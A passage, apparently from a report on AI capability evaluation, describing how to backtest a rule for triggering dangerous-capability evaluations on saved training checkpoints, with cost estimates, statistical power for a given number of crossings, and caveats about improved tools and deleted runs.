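3. Go through that lineage's checkpoints in order, giving the model only the scores that would have existed at each date, and record when it would have ordered an evaluation.
4. Find the true crossing by running the confirmatory evaluation on saved checkpoints. These must include a random sample of those that the rule passed over.
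5. Compare the delay with that of a fixed schedule with the same number of evaluations.

The comparison in the last step is essential because almost any rule finds crossings quickly if it triggers enough tests. The second step avoids fitting the model to every lineage at once, which would give it information about the jump it is supposed to detect.

In cybersecurity, the developer could test every checkpoint instead of a sample. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, ten runs of AISI's hardest range on each of 52 weekly checkpoints would come to about $87,000. In biology, where confirmation may need laboratory work, the developer could limit the number of evaluations by using a search that halves the interval each time.

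The number of crossings limits what such a test can show. If visible jumps are common, the combined rule should beat a fixed schedule by about 3.5 weeks. If that difference has a standard deviation of three weeks across crossings, a test with five crossings would estimate the average gain to within 3.7 weeks, which is too imprecise to be useful. A test with 20 independent crossings would estimate it to within 1.4 weeks.

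Testing the rule on old checkpoints can also make it look better than it is. Today's evaluators have better tools, so a saved model may now pass a test that it would have failed at the time. Running the evaluation with both the old and new tools would show how much the tools affect the result. The archive may also be incomplete if staff deleted runs that worried them or that they abandoned early. The developer should report the number of missing checkpoints with the result and keep every checkpoint that a future test might need.
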